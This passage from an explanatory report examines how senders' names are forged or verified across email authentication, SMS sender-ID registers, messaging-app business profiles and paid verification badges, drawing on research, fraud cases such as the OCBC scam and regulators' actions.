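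Few domain owners had published a DMARC record, and fewer had set a strict policy. In January 2018, Hu and Wang found a valid DMARC record on 5.1% of the million most popular web domains and a "reject" policy on 0.6%. *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023) found DMARC records on 6.6% of the .com domains that had mail servers in January 2023. The surveys covered different sets of domains, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

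Part of the reason for caution is that legitimate mail can also fail authentication. A bank may write to a customer's university alumni address, which forwards the message to another mailbox. SPF then fails because the university's server isn't on the bank's SPF list, although the bank's DKIM signature normally stays valid. Mailing lists cause more trouble because many add a footer, which breaks the signature as well. If subscribers' mail providers then reject the message, the list software may treat their addresses as no longer working and unsubscribe them.

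Herr and Levine therefore forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, receivers must instead treat the message as suspicious. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy. They concede that few organisations or receivers follow this kind of advice, and that it is unlikely to change their behaviour.

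Mailing lists have adapted to DMARC by rewriting the From address. A post by bob@example.com may go out from an address at the list's own domain, with Bob's name still in the display name. That message passes DMARC, but like a message that spoofs the display name, it shows a person's name in front of a domain that isn't theirs.

### Warnings to the reader

A service that delivers doubtful mail can warn the reader. In Hu and Wang's test, nine of the 35 services showed a warning on any forged message, and only four showed one in their mobile apps. Some displays made the forgery more convincing. When the researchers forged the address of a known contact, 25 services automatically showed that contact's photo, details or past messages. Seznam, a Czech service, put a green tick and the words "trusted address" on a forged address.

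To test whether warnings work, the researchers recruited 488 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for what they described as a survey of email habits. Ten days later, they sent a phishing message with the forged address of the marketplace's support desk to the 355 people whose mail programs allowed tracking. They added a warning to about half of the messages. Among people who opened the message, 46 of 94 (48.9%) clicked the link when there was no warning, and 32 of 86 (37.2%) clicked it when there was one.

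Hu and Wang conclude that warnings reduce the risk but can't remove it. The evidence that warnings help is weak, since a difference at least as large as the one they observed would occur about 13% of the time if warnings had no effect (p = 0.13). The evidence that risk remains is much stronger, because more than a third of those who opened the message with a warning clicked anyway.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the warnings. Most services that warned their users put the warning in the body of the message, so the researchers could write one themselves. A fraudster can write there too, and could add a line stating that the service has verified the sender.

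Gmail changed its display after the researchers reported their findings. By June 2018 its web version showed a written warning on forged Gmail addresses, and its mobile app had stopped showing profile photos on unverified mail.

### One message, two readings

Hu and Wang's forgeries got through because domain owners hadn't published strict records or services didn't act on them. Chen and colleagues assumed that both sides did everything right, and looked for forged addresses that would still pass. They found 18 types of attack and tested them on ten mail providers and 19 mail programs. Every provider and program was vulnerable to some of the attacks.

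The attacks work because several pieces of software, often by different authors, read the same message. If an attacker can make them read it differently, one checks the attacker's domain while another displays the victim's. For example, the email standard requires exactly one From line, but 19 of the 29 servers and programs the researchers tested accepted messages with several. Apple's iCloud server checked the first From line and iCloud's web page displayed the last, so an attacker could put their own address first and a bank's last.

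Another attack made Gmail show a message as signed by facebook.com. A DKIM signature contains the signing domain and a "selector", a label that identifies which of the domain's keys the receiver should fetch. The attacker gave facebook.com as the domain, and in the selector wrote their own domain followed by a null character, which some software treats as the end of a piece of text. Gmail's DKIM software built a lookup name that ended in facebook.com, but its DNS software stopped reading at the null character and fetched the key from the attacker's domain. That key matched the attacker's signature, so the message passed both DKIM and DMARC.

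Other attacks reused genuine messages. A DKIM signature may cover only part of a message, so an attacker can take a signed email from a real company, add text outside the signed part, and send it on with the signature intact. All ten providers were vulnerable to attacks of this kind and to mismatches between server and mail program, and six were also vulnerable to mismatches inside the server.

These results describe software from 2020, and providers may have fixed the individual faults. The underlying problem remained in 2024, when researchers got forged addresses past DMARC with several methods that were already known. The 2026 standard (Herr and Levine) doesn't close the gap either. Under it, the DMARC check stops without a result if a message has several From domains, but the receiver may go ahead with the check anyway. The handling of malformed messages is out of scope.

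### The unchecked Sender field

An email's Sender field is supposed to show who sent the message on another person's behalf, and AI agents also act on behalf of their principals. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested in *FakeBehalf* whether anyone checks this field. They sent messages from their own authenticated domain with a false Sender field, such as an administrator's address at Google. All 16 mail providers in the test delivered these messages to the inbox without a warning. Thirteen of 20 mail programs use only the Sender field to show who sent a message for the author.

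The researchers then asked 50 university students to play an assistant who sorts a manager's mail. Each student judged five messages. The last was a phishing message, and the researchers randomly varied the address it displayed as having sent it on the author's behalf:

| Address shown as sending on the author's behalf | Students | Judged it legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator at the recipient's own organisation | 18 | 9 |
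| Someone at another organisation | 10 | 3 |
| The attacker's own domain | 14 | 1 |
| None | 8 | 1 |

Ma and colleagues report that the deceptive Sender field misled 50% of the participants, but that figure covers only the 18 students who saw the address from their own organisation, nine of whom were fooled. Across all four groups, 14 of the 50 students were fooled. The groups are also small. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference between nine of 18 and one of eight in another group, so chance could explain the gap. Some students said the unexpected address made them more suspicious, which suggests that a false Sender field can also work against the attacker.

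Ma and colleagues also combined the false Sender field with six ways of writing a malformed From line, four of them already known. The resulting messages reached the inbox at half of the 16 providers. Each of the 20 mail programs was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, showing the forged address as the author and the attacker's address nowhere. Only one of the 16 providers' own webmail pages was vulnerable. Many of these pages use the provider's own records to show who really sent a message, and other companies' mail programs can't read those records.

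To fix this, the researchers propose that the first receiving server delete any Sender field it gets and, if the author and the envelope sender differ, write a new one from the envelope sender. The reader would then never see the sender's own claim about who sent the message. Four of the 16 providers already did something similar by deleting or correcting false Sender fields. The fix needs an exception for companies that send mail for others, and it wouldn't help people using the seven of 20 mail programs that didn't display the field.

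### Bulk-sender rules and the new DMARC standard

In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, and Microsoft followed in 2025, according to Misle (2026), an engineer at the email security company Red Sift. A DMARC policy of "none" was enough. The rules made it easier for receivers to tell which domain a bulk mailing comes from. They have little effect on the fraud against the clerk, because that takes a single message, and a fraudster who sends in bulk can authenticate their own domain as easily as a shop can.

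The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical standards for email, issued DMARC in 2015 only as an informational document. In May 2026 the revised version became a Proposed Standard. *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*, an article by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, suggests that the new status may prompt more organisations to adopt DMARC.

The revision lets owners set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as an invented billing.harbour.example. It also bars owners who publish a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone. Many SPF lists are far too long, and a stranger who sends from a listed server can get a pass the domain's owner never intended. The working group debated removing SPF from DMARC, but Herr and Levine report that it reached no consensus.

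### Verified logos and name filters

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) lets a mail program show a company's logo next to a message that passes DMARC. In 2018 Hu and Wang described BIMI as a new protocol that would probably spread as slowly as DMARC had. Gmail has since adopted it, and requires a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for the sender's right to use the logo. That makes the logo a stronger label than the display name, which nobody vouches for.

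The logo can confirm that a message comes from a company, but its absence proves little, because many honest companies don't take part. It also has the same limits as DMARC, so a criminal who breaks into a company's mailbox may send mail with the company's logo on it. And it doesn't help the clerk at Harbour Foods tell whether the message comes from Maria, because individual people don't have registered logos.

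Name filters come closer to solving the clerk's problem. Google and Microsoft let organisations flag incoming mail that has a staff member's name but an outside address. The filter checks the display name and address against a list the sender can't edit, which partly ties the name to the address. It would flag the message from the false Maria at ledgerpost.example.

The filter protects only the names on its list, so a fraudster can pose as a supplier's bookkeeper instead, or write "M. Lopez" if the matching is strict. Looser matching flags more legitimate mail, including messages from strangers named Maria Lopez, from the real Maria when she uses her personal account, and from mailing lists that put her name in front of their own address. A clerk who sees such flags every day may stop reading them.

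## Text messages: sender names and national registers

The sender field of a text message can hold either a phone number or an alphanumeric sender ID, which is a name of up to 11 letters and digits, such as "AusPost". Texts from banks and couriers often show only this name, whereas an email also shows an address that a careful reader can look at.

Someone texting from a phone can't choose the sender name, because the mobile network fills in their number. Companies send texts from software, usually through an aggregator, which collects messages from many companies and passes them to the mobile networks. The company types in the name it wants, and the networks carry it to the recipient's phone. Where nobody checks the name, a fraudster with an account at a careless aggregator in any country can type in a bank's name.

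The phone then groups messages with the same sender field into one thread. This works well for numbers, since a number belongs to one subscriber. When the sender is a name, the phone has nothing else to compare, so it puts a forged message under the bank's real ones. The Australian internet provider iiNet warns its customers about this in *Text messages*. The effect is like that of the mail services that show a known contact's photo beside a forged email, except that here the victim's own history with the bank makes the forgery look genuine.

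### The OCBC scam

In December 2021 criminals sent texts under the name of OCBC, Singapore's second-largest bank. The texts claimed there was a problem with the customer's account and gave a link to resolve it (Singapore Police Force, *Police Advisory On Phishing Text Messages Targeting OCBC Bank Customers*, 2021). The link led to a fake bank website. The bank's investigation found that victims typed in their log-in details and one-time PINs, which let the criminals take over their accounts (bank statement in Borneo Bulletin, *OCBC to give SGD13.7M in goodwill payouts after scam*).

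On 30 December the police counted at least 469 victims and losses of S$8.5 million. OCBC (2022) put the final count at 790 victims and S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,300 each. The police count covered only reports made in December, and more victims came forward in January, according to Bloomberg's *OCBC to Give S$13.7 Million of Goodwill Payouts After Scam*. Victims lost about 80% of the money, roughly S$11 million, between 23 and 30 December.

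OCBC repaid every victim in full, calling this a one-off gesture of goodwill. Singapore's central bank also required it to hold about S$330 million in additional capital, according to PhishProtection's *OCBC Phishing Scam*. OCBC paid even though it was not the party best placed to check the sender name, since a bank can't stop a stranger from typing its name into an aggregator's software.

### How Singapore's register works

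Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), had started a pilot register of sender names in August 2021. The surge in scams led it to open the full register sooner than planned, in March 2022, according to IMDA (2022). Networks then blocked texts that misused a registered name. But registration was voluntary, and a fraudster could still use the name of an organisation that hadn't registered, or invent a name. IMDA gave both gaps as its reasons for making registration compulsory from 31 January 2023.

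IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* and the registry operator's own guidance, SGNIC's *SMS Sender ID Registry*, set out the procedure:

1. The organisation needs a unique entity number (UEN), which Singapore's government agencies issue to companies, charities, societies and religious bodies. A foreign firm has to set up a local subsidiary or register a branch to get one.
2. It applies for the name. The registry assigns names first come, first served, and may ask whether the applicant has a trademark or another legitimate claim.
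3. It chooses an aggregator that IMDA has licensed and that takes part in the register. Aggregators must verify their customers' UENs, under the plan described in Global Compliance News' *Singapore government proposes full SMS Sender ID registration* (2022). If an overseas branch sends texts under the local company's name, it must give the aggregator a letter of authorisation from that company.
4. When a text arrives with an unregistered name, "Likely-SCAM" appears in place of the name.

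Besides warning the recipient, the replacement removes the forged name, so the phone can't file the text with the bank's real messages. It also collects all such texts in one thread, which IMDA compares to a spam bin. Unlike most email warnings, it appears in a field that the fraudster no longer controls.

IMDA planned to relabel unregistered texts for about six months and then block them. As far as official statements show, the blocking hasn't started. In July 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Combating Fixed Deposit Scams* (2024) still described labelling. SureSMS, a company that sends bulk texts, states in *SMS rules for Singapore* that the labels will continue "until further notice". Burst SMS, another bulk-text company, tells customers in *Singapore Sender ID Registration Requirements* that unregistered texts will not arrive at all, but the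 ministry's reply is the better authority.

### Testing the before-and-after figures

IMDA's *Full SMS Sender ID Registration is to be required by January 2023* (2022) credits the voluntary register with a 64% fall in text message scams from the last quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022. These scams made up around 8% of scam reports in the second quarter, down from 10% in 2021.

The 64% fall is measured from the last quarter of 2021, which included the OCBC scam, so almost any later quarter would look good by comparison. Official figures allow a rough estimate of how unusual that quarter was. Police recorded 23,933 scams in 2021, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, so a 10% share by text is about 2,400. They recorded 13,576 in the first half of 2022, so an 8% share of one quarter's cases is about 540. If 540 is 64% below the last quarter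 of 2021, that quarter had about 1,500 text scams, leaving about 900 for the previous nine months, or 300 a quarter. By this estimate, text scams were still more common in the spring of 2022 than before the OCBC wave. The estimate assumes that both of IMDA's figures count the same kind of case, but the gap between 540 and 300 is too wide for rounding to explain.

Other changes happened around the same time. The Singapore Police Force's *Five things you should know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Report* (2023) reports that banks removed clickable links from texts and emails and gave customers a "kill switch" to freeze their accounts. If a bank never sends links, its customers can suspect any link that appears under its name. Mobile networks did not start filtering out texts with malicious links until the end of October 2022, so the filters can't explain the early fall, but they affect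 every later figure.

The longer record looks better for texts:

| Year | All scam cases | Cases that began with a text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | about 2,400 | 10% |
| 2024 | 51,501 | about 1,290 | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 450 | 1.2% |

The 2024 figure is calculated from the 65% fall between 2024 and 2025 that Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), reported to parliament. The ministry attributed the fall to measures against SIM card misuse and tougher enforcement. The register is unlikely to explain it, because registration had already been compulsory for almost a year when 2024 began. Networks also blocked around 40 million suspected scam texts in 2025.

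Some of the fraud may have moved from texts to other channels. Total scams more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while text scams roughly halved. In the first half of 2023, just after registration became compulsory, police listed messaging platforms such as WhatsApp and Telegram first among scammers' ways of reaching victims, and texts fifth (BusinessToday's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$334.5 million from Jan-Jun 2023* (2023)). Cases that began on social media rose from 7,539 in 2022 to 13,725 in 2023, according to Malay Mail (2024). These figures fit displacement but don't prove it. Many of the scams on these platforms involve fake sellers or fake jobs, which never depended on a bank's name at the top of a text and might have grown anyway.

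The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The police report that scammers are shifting from mobile lines to online platforms, and describe phishing messages from fake couriers that arrive by Apple's iMessage from random email addresses or overseas numbers. The register doesn't apply to these messages because iMessage sends them over the internet.

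The same brief has the best evidence that a register can protect a particular name. All Singapore government agencies now text under one name, "gov.sg", and have sent 360 million messages with it. No scam text has come from that name. Yet scams by people posing as government officials more than doubled in 2025, from 1,504 cases to 3,363, before falling in the first half of 2026. The scammers usually used phone calls and WhatsApp, where they could claim to be officials without using the "gov.sg" name.

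### Ireland and Australia

| | Singapore | Ireland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory since 31 January 2023 | Compulsory; labels began on 3 July 2025 | Required since 1 July 2026 to keep a name on texts; no closing date |
| An unregistered name becomes | "Likely-SCAM" | "Likely Scam" | "Unverified" |
| Blocking | Planned for mid-2023, then put off | Planned for 3 October 2025, then put off | No date |

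Ireland also tried a voluntary scheme first, but too few organisations joined, according to Commsrisk, a news site on telecoms fraud. Under the compulsory register, providers must check each sender name against the list. The regulator, ComReg, postponed blocking because some providers still had technical faults in September 2025, according to its *SMS Sender ID Registry*. Some registered names were also being replaced with "Likely Scam". With blocking, a fault of that kind would stop a hospital's reminder from arriving instead of only making it look suspicious. By 20 August 2026 the register held 21,569 names from 15,923 owners, and ComReg still promised blocking only "at a later date".

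The Irish figures so far don't show that fraudulent texts have declined. The mobile operator Three Ireland intercepted 650,000 fraudulent texts in the first five months of 2026, compared with nearly 500,000 in all of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Up to 26 million scam calls intercepted by just one operator* (2026). The increase could mean more fraud or better filters. In June 2026, eleven months after labelling began, Bank of Ireland reported a sharp rise in texts impersonating it. Moore (2026) reports in *Bank of Ireland warns of 'significant spike' in scam texts* that the texts often mentioned a declined transaction and pressed the customer to ring a number.

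Australia has stricter requirements for carriers that vouch for sender names. The carrier must verify that the customer has a legitimate reason to use the name, such as a match with its business name or trademark, according to *Australian telcos SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025) from the telecoms regulator ACMA. Participating carriers may offer sender names only to organisations with an Australian business number. Courts can fine a carrier up to A$250,000 for each breach, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026).

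"Unverified" is also a more accurate label than "Likely Scam". ACMA tells the public that such a text may come from an honest business that hasn't registered yet. But the phone puts that business's texts in the same thread as the scams, so a patient who finds real appointment reminders there every month has some reason to start trusting the thread. The scheme has run for only a few months, too short a time to measure its effect on fraud.

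Britain's regulator, Ofcom, told mobile operators and aggregators in July 2026 to verify the identity of business senders and block fraudulent messages themselves, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*.

### What gets past a register

A voluntary register does little to stop lookalike sender names, because a misspelt bank name isn't on the list and so is delivered unchanged. A compulsory register relabels the misspelt name unless the fraudster registers it, so protection then depends on how the registry decides who may have a name. In Singapore, a company number and a quick application are most of what an applicant needs. Criminals can get company numbers, and the police report that scammers there have used shell companies to get SIM cards. Australia's test is stricter, but somebody could still set up a business whose name resembles a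 bank's. Neither test helps much with a vague name such as "CardAlert", which a reader may take for any bank.

Ordinary phone numbers are outside all three registers. Singapore's rules don't cover texts from a SIM card, because those texts carry the number of a real line. In early 2024 there were more cases in Singapore of a scam in which texts impersonating banks offered high interest on deposits and gave a number to contact. The ministry advised customers that banks never text from personal numbers. This advice is sound, but it relies on customers to remember it and notice that the bank's name is missing from the top of the message. Criminals were also buying local SIM cards to get around the blocks on overseas calls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2024 on Advancing the Fight Against Scams* (2024). Singapore has since limited each person to ten monthly-contract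 SIM cards.

An illegal base station, a radio transmitter small enough to carry in a car, bypasses the carriers' networks by imitating a mobile mast. Nearby phones connect to it, and its operator can then text them under any name. This works because second-generation (2G) networks check a phone's identity, but the phone doesn't check the network's. No aggregator or carrier handles the message, so nobody checks the name against a register, and the phone puts the text in the bank's thread, as it did in 2021.

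In the Philippines, scam texts rose from 37,609 in the third quarter of 2025 to 71,751 in the fourth, according to data from the call-screening app Whoscall reported by Dito sa Pilipinas (2026). The article links the surge to these devices, which it calls IMSI catchers after the subscriber code they collect from phones. The count doesn't separate texts sent from illegal base stations from other scam texts. Unlike sending through an aggregator account, this method requires somebody to take the equipment to where the victims are. Some phones let their owners switch off 2G, which blocks the easiest way for the devices to reach them.

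## Messaging apps: business profiles, profile names and badges

Messages on WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Microsoft Teams travel over the internet, so the registers that now cover text message sender names do not apply to them. The company that runs each app decides who may use which name. Most apps require users to prove something, usually control of a phone number, to have an account, but show other people a name that the user typed. Some add a badge, whose meaning depends on the app, the year and sometimes whether the account's owner pays.

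### What a business fills in on WhatsApp

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, offers businesses two products, one of which is a free app for small firms. Meta's *Onboarding 101*, a guide for these firms, tells the owner to verify a phone number and then enter a business name, category, photo, description, address, opening hours, email and website. The guide doesn't tell the owner to verify any of the other details. A fraudster with a SIM card can enter a bank's name, head office address and logo.

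Larger companies connect their own software to the WhatsApp Business Platform. A company must supply a display name when it registers a number, but Meta reviews the name only when the number reaches a higher messaging limit, according to Meta's *Display names*, updated in June 2026. Before approval, the name appears in the number's profile. After approval, it can also appear at the top of the chat and in the customer's chat list. Unreviewed names are thus less visible than reviewed ones, a safeguard that most mail programs lack. If the customer has saved the number under another name, WhatsApp shows that name instead.

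A company can change its WhatsApp display name up to ten times in 30 days, and each new name is reviewed. The naming rules forbid words such as "Official" and "Verified", according to DoubleTick's *Display Name Guidelines for WhatsApp Business Platform*, a software vendor's summary. Without that rule, a business could use its display name to claim that it was verified.

When a company's software requests a number's display name from WhatsApp, the name comes back in a field called "verified_name". That field holds the name the business submitted for review, whether or not it was approved. The review result is in a separate field called "name_status", so a program that relied on the label "verified_name" alone would treat an unapproved name as a verified one.

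### WhatsApp's blue check

A business can get a blue check beside its name in two ways, and the free one is to become an Official Business Account. Meta's *Official Business Accounts*, updated in May 2026, requires the company to have used the platform for at least 30 days, passed Meta's check of the business, switched on two-step verification and had its display name approved. Numbers on the small-business app aren't eligible.

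Those firms can pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that WhatsApp (2024) announced for businesses that June. Meta tells subscribers that the badge means it has verified "you are who you say you are". It bases this on the business's activity across Meta's services, and the business can also provide documents. A long record of activity is some evidence that a business is real, since fraudsters' accounts tend to be new, but a company registration is stronger evidence of its legal name.

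The check has changed meaning since WhatsApp introduced it in 2017. It was green then and showed only that the phone number belonged to a business (Fortune, 2017). An earlier version of Meta's *Official Business Accounts* reserved it for "notable" brands, meaning those with substantial news coverage. That version warned against treating notability as a sign of authenticity, although a separate condition required Meta to have verified the business. Meta has since dropped the notability test, so small but genuine firms can now get the check, and customers who learned that it marked famous brands would be mistaken.

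The check also covers less of the profile than a user might assume. A business with an Official Business Account has to ask Meta's support staff to change its display name, but it can edit its profile picture, email address, website and description at any time. A criminal who took over a genuine account could keep the name and replace the website.

Meta reports that the Meta Verified badge nearly doubles the number of people who feel sure of a business's identity, based on an online survey it commissioned of 3,974 people in 44 countries. The survey measured people's confidence, not whether they were right, so the result also indicates how useful the badge would be to an impostor.

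### Frauds that used false profiles

In the United Arab Emirates, where shops and property companies use WhatsApp to reach customers, scammers set up fake business accounts. WhatsApp responded by messaging users to advise them to look for the blue check, according to Gulf News' *Avoid WhatsApp scams in UAE*. This advice helps users recognize a large chain that has the check, but not the many honest small firms that have never applied for one.

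The total cost of false business profiles is unknown. WhatsApp says it banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but that figure doesn't separate business profiles from personal ones.

By November 2025, Singapore's police had recorded over 120 cases in which scammers posed as SingPost, the national postal company, on iMessage or Google Messages. Both apps show internet messages beside ordinary texts, so a person who has learned to trust "gov.sg" at the top of a text may trust it at the top of an iMessage too. The police therefore issued directives giving Apple and Google six days to block or filter names that imitate government agencies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). The companies also had to hide the profile names of unknown senders or show them less prominently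 than the phone number. Both agreed to comply. A company that disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day if the offence continues.

The order to demote profile names is sound, because it puts the identifier the network assigned above the one the sender wrote. But fraudsters can manage without a profile name. AsiaOne's *Apple iMessage courier phishing scams* (2026) reports that in August 2026 police put losses from iMessages impersonating couriers at about S$2.2 million, up from S$1.2 million two weeks earlier. Police had disrupted more than 30,000 iMessage accounts linked to the campaign since June. The scammers sometimes wrote from email addresses that resembled a courier's, and their links led to lookalike websites where victims entered card details or bank passwords to pay a small fee.

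Some of the messages asked the recipient to reply "Y" or "1". Apple makes links from unknown senders unclickable until the recipient replies, because it assumes people reply to senders they know. Victims who replied therefore made the scammers' links clickable.

### Verified senders in RCS

Rich Communication Services (RCS), the successor to SMS, works through mobile carriers and apps such as Google Messages. It can show a business sender's name and logo with a check mark. The directives to Google concerned personal RCS messages, where people choose their own profile names. Business senders go through a separate process that ties the name to the sender's address.

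The GSMA, the mobile carriers' trade association, set out the design in GSMA's *RCS Verified Sender Product Feature Implementation Guideline* (2019), a non-binding document:

1. The business asks a verification authority to check it. The authority may be a specialist company, a carrier or a government department.
2. The authority puts the sender's name, a digest of its logo and its RCS address into one file and signs the file digitally.
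3. The platform that sends the business's messages attaches the signature to the sender's profile.
4. The recipient's carrier checks that it trusts the authority, that the signature is valid, and that the signed details match the profile.
5. The carrier tells the phone the result, and the phone shows a check mark. It should also be able to show who did the checking and when the verification expires.

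If the business changes its name, logo or address, it has to be verified again. With WhatsApp's blue check, changing the profile picture doesn't require new verification.

The suggested checks include company registration details, government ID for the person applying, a letter on the company's letterhead and proof of the right to the name, such as a trademark certificate. The authority should also confirm the request through a publicly listed phone number, so that an impostor can't supply an accomplice's number.

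The GSMA acknowledges weaknesses in the design. The check mark's reliability depends on protection against forged RCS addresses, which the guideline leaves to carriers and platforms. Companies in different countries that share a brand name may all pass verification. One careless participant could damage trust in the whole system, and liability for a fraud depends on the contracts between the parties. The GSMA recommends that the authority be independent but accepts that a platform may verify its own customers while the market is young, although such a platform has a commercial reason to approve them.

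Google's current procedure is simpler. Its documentation calls a business's sender account an "agent", a term that does not imply artificial intelligence here. Google's *Brand verification* requires the messaging company that sets up the account to name an employee of the brand. Google, the carriers or both then contact that employee, who confirms the sender's details and the messaging company's right to manage the account. According to Google's *Verify and launch your agent*, who does the checking depends on the carrier. Once the account launches, Google Messages shows a check mark next to its name, and a details page shows who verified it.

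Under this procedure the applicant supplies the contact who vouches for the application. Google restricts which email addresses it accepts, and an applicant can upload letters of authorisation, but the GSMA's publicly listed number is harder for an impostor to arrange. Google plans to close part of this gap with signed tokens from recognised verification authorities. Certain carriers will later refuse to launch a sender without one, and the sender's name, logo and banner must exactly match those in the token. Phones will eventually check the tokens themselves instead of relying on the carrier to report the result correctly.

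Verification doesn't stop a business from sending unwanted messages. In 2022 many people in India received several advertisements a day over RCS, often from senders labelled "Verified Business". Google said the advertisers were breaking its rules and temporarily disabled the feature in India, according to Android Authority. Pastor Nieto (2026) writes for Google in *Building trust and blocking spam with RCS for Business* that the badge "dramatically reduces the risk of phishing attempts", but gives no figures. The same article describes filters that scan messages and links and suspend unsafe business senders, which suggests that the badge alone isn't enough.

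### The Signal account named after Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 somebody created an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the account's owner contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable that warned US embassies. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the targets and texted another an invitation to talk on Signal. The cable mentions AI-generated text and voice messages, and the likely goal, according to the cable, was to gain "access to information or accounts".

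The Signal profile name was written as an email address ending in state.gov. Such an address is subject to the State Department's checks for its domain when it is used in email, but in Signal it was only text in a free-text field. It still looked like something only the department could issue. It wasn't a working email address, according to NBC News, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

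Signal ties each account to a phone number, though by default it hides the number from people who don't already have it. Two users can also compare a "safety number", a code derived from both accounts' keys, to confirm that nobody is intercepting their messages. Neither helps much with a stranger's first message. A foreign minister who has never talked to Rubio on Signal has no earlier number or code to compare with the new one, and comparing safety numbers with an impostor would only confirm that nobody is between the minister and the impostor. The useful identifiers were the contact details that the minister's staff already had for the State Department.

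There is no public evidence that any of the targets was fooled. An official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to PBS. The cable suggested that diplomats warn their contacts about fake accounts, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. Rubio told reporters that he generally deals with foreign counterparts through official channels to avoid this risk, according to Psaledakis's *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*. Official channels work because the ministries on both sides checked the contact details beforehand. An agent has the same advantage if its standing instructions include its owner's user ID.

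### The "Help Desk" on Microsoft Teams

Microsoft Teams is a workplace program for chat and calls. Each organisation runs its own area, called a tenant, and its administrator chooses the names of the accounts in it. Under the default settings, people in one tenant could message and call people in another. An attacker could open a new tenant and, as its administrator, create an account called "Help Desk" and call another organisation's employees.

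Microsoft described an early version in August 2023. Midnight Blizzard, its name for a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into tenants belonging to small businesses. The group renamed the tenants, added subdomains with security-related names, and messaged staff at other organisations while posing as technical support. It tried to persuade them to enter a code in the app that approves their logins. Microsoft counted fewer than 40 affected organisations.

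Criminals later combined the name with an emergency they had created. The security company Sophos reported in January 2025 that one employee received more than 3,000 junk emails in 45 minutes and then a Teams call from "Help Desk Manager", an account outside the organisation. The employee accepted and gave the caller control of their screen, and the caller installed malicious software.

Teams did provide a stable identifier, because every account has an address that includes its tenant's domain, which an attacker can't change to match the victim's own. Teams also marks people from other organisations as external. But the employee's company bought its IT support from another firm, so the employee would expect the real help desk to call from outside. The external label couldn't show whether the call was genuine unless the employee knew which outside firm was entitled to call. The attackers'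 domains could also mislead, because a new tenant gets a free address under onmicrosoft.com, a domain Microsoft owns, and the customer chooses the part in front.

An administrator can close most of this gap by allowing outside contact only from listed domains. In Sophos' case, the company's list would include its IT supplier and exclude the stranger's "Help Desk" account. The administrator then has to add each new client or supplier, and an attacker who breaks into a listed firm can still contact staff.

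### Twitter sells the blue check

Badges are meant to spare people these comparisons, but the verification behind a badge can change while the badge looks the same. Until November 2022, Twitter gave its blue check for free to accounts it judged authentic, notable and active. Holders had to show who they were, for example with an official document or an email address at a relevant organisation. The system was slow and often seemed arbitrary, but the badge was evidence of identity.

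On 9 November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began giving the same blue check to anyone who paid $7.99 a month, without asking for proof of identity. The next day, an account with a blue check, the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly and the handle @EliLillyandCo announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly apologised from its real account, @LillyPad. Others bought checks for accounts posing as Nintendo and the basketball player LeBron James. Twitter suspended sales within days.

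A Twitter handle is unique, so the impostor could not have taken @LillyPad. But a reader had to know that @LillyPad was the company's handle, and the false one looked more official. The check had linked handle to company, but Twitter had stopped doing the verification behind it without changing its appearance. Readers could click on the check to see whether the holder had subscribed or was notable, but few people would click on a symbol they thought they understood.

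Twitter resumed subscription sales in December 2022 with new conditions. Subscribers had to confirm a phone number, new accounts had to wait, and staff reviewed each account before it got the check. These steps make bulk impersonation harder, but a confirmed number and a record of recent use show only that somebody is using the account. Companies could get a gold check through a separate scheme.

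In April 2023 Twitter removed the old checks from people who hadn't subscribed, then gave free ones to some celebrities, so for a time a check didn't reliably show even that the account holder had paid. Twitter labelled the novelist Stephen King's account as a subscriber's, with a verified phone number, but King said that neither was true.

### The European Commission's decision on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X (Twitter until 2023) €120 million for its blue check and two breaches of transparency rules. The fine was issued under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X deceived users by calling accounts "verified" when anyone could pay for the status and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. This exposed users to impersonation and other scams. The Commission added that the law doesn't require platforms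 to verify users but forbids them to claim falsely that they have.

When the Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024, Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, defended the sale of checks by arguing that verification open to everyone was better than verification for a privileged few. The old system did exclude many genuine people. But the Commission's complaint was about what X told readers the check meant, not who could have one, and it would not have applied to a badge sold under the name "subscriber". In February 2026 X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, alleging a superficial investigation and serious procedural errors.

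Meta also sells a blue check, but not for payment alone. Under its terms for Meta One, a subscription it is testing, a customer may subscribe without passing verification but gets no badge. Meta may also remove the badge if the holder changes their name and it no longer matches what they uploaded. Someone who sees the badge is relying on Meta's identity check, which depends on how much a record of activity on Facebook or Instagram can establish about the person behind it.

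## Website certificates: company names and domain names

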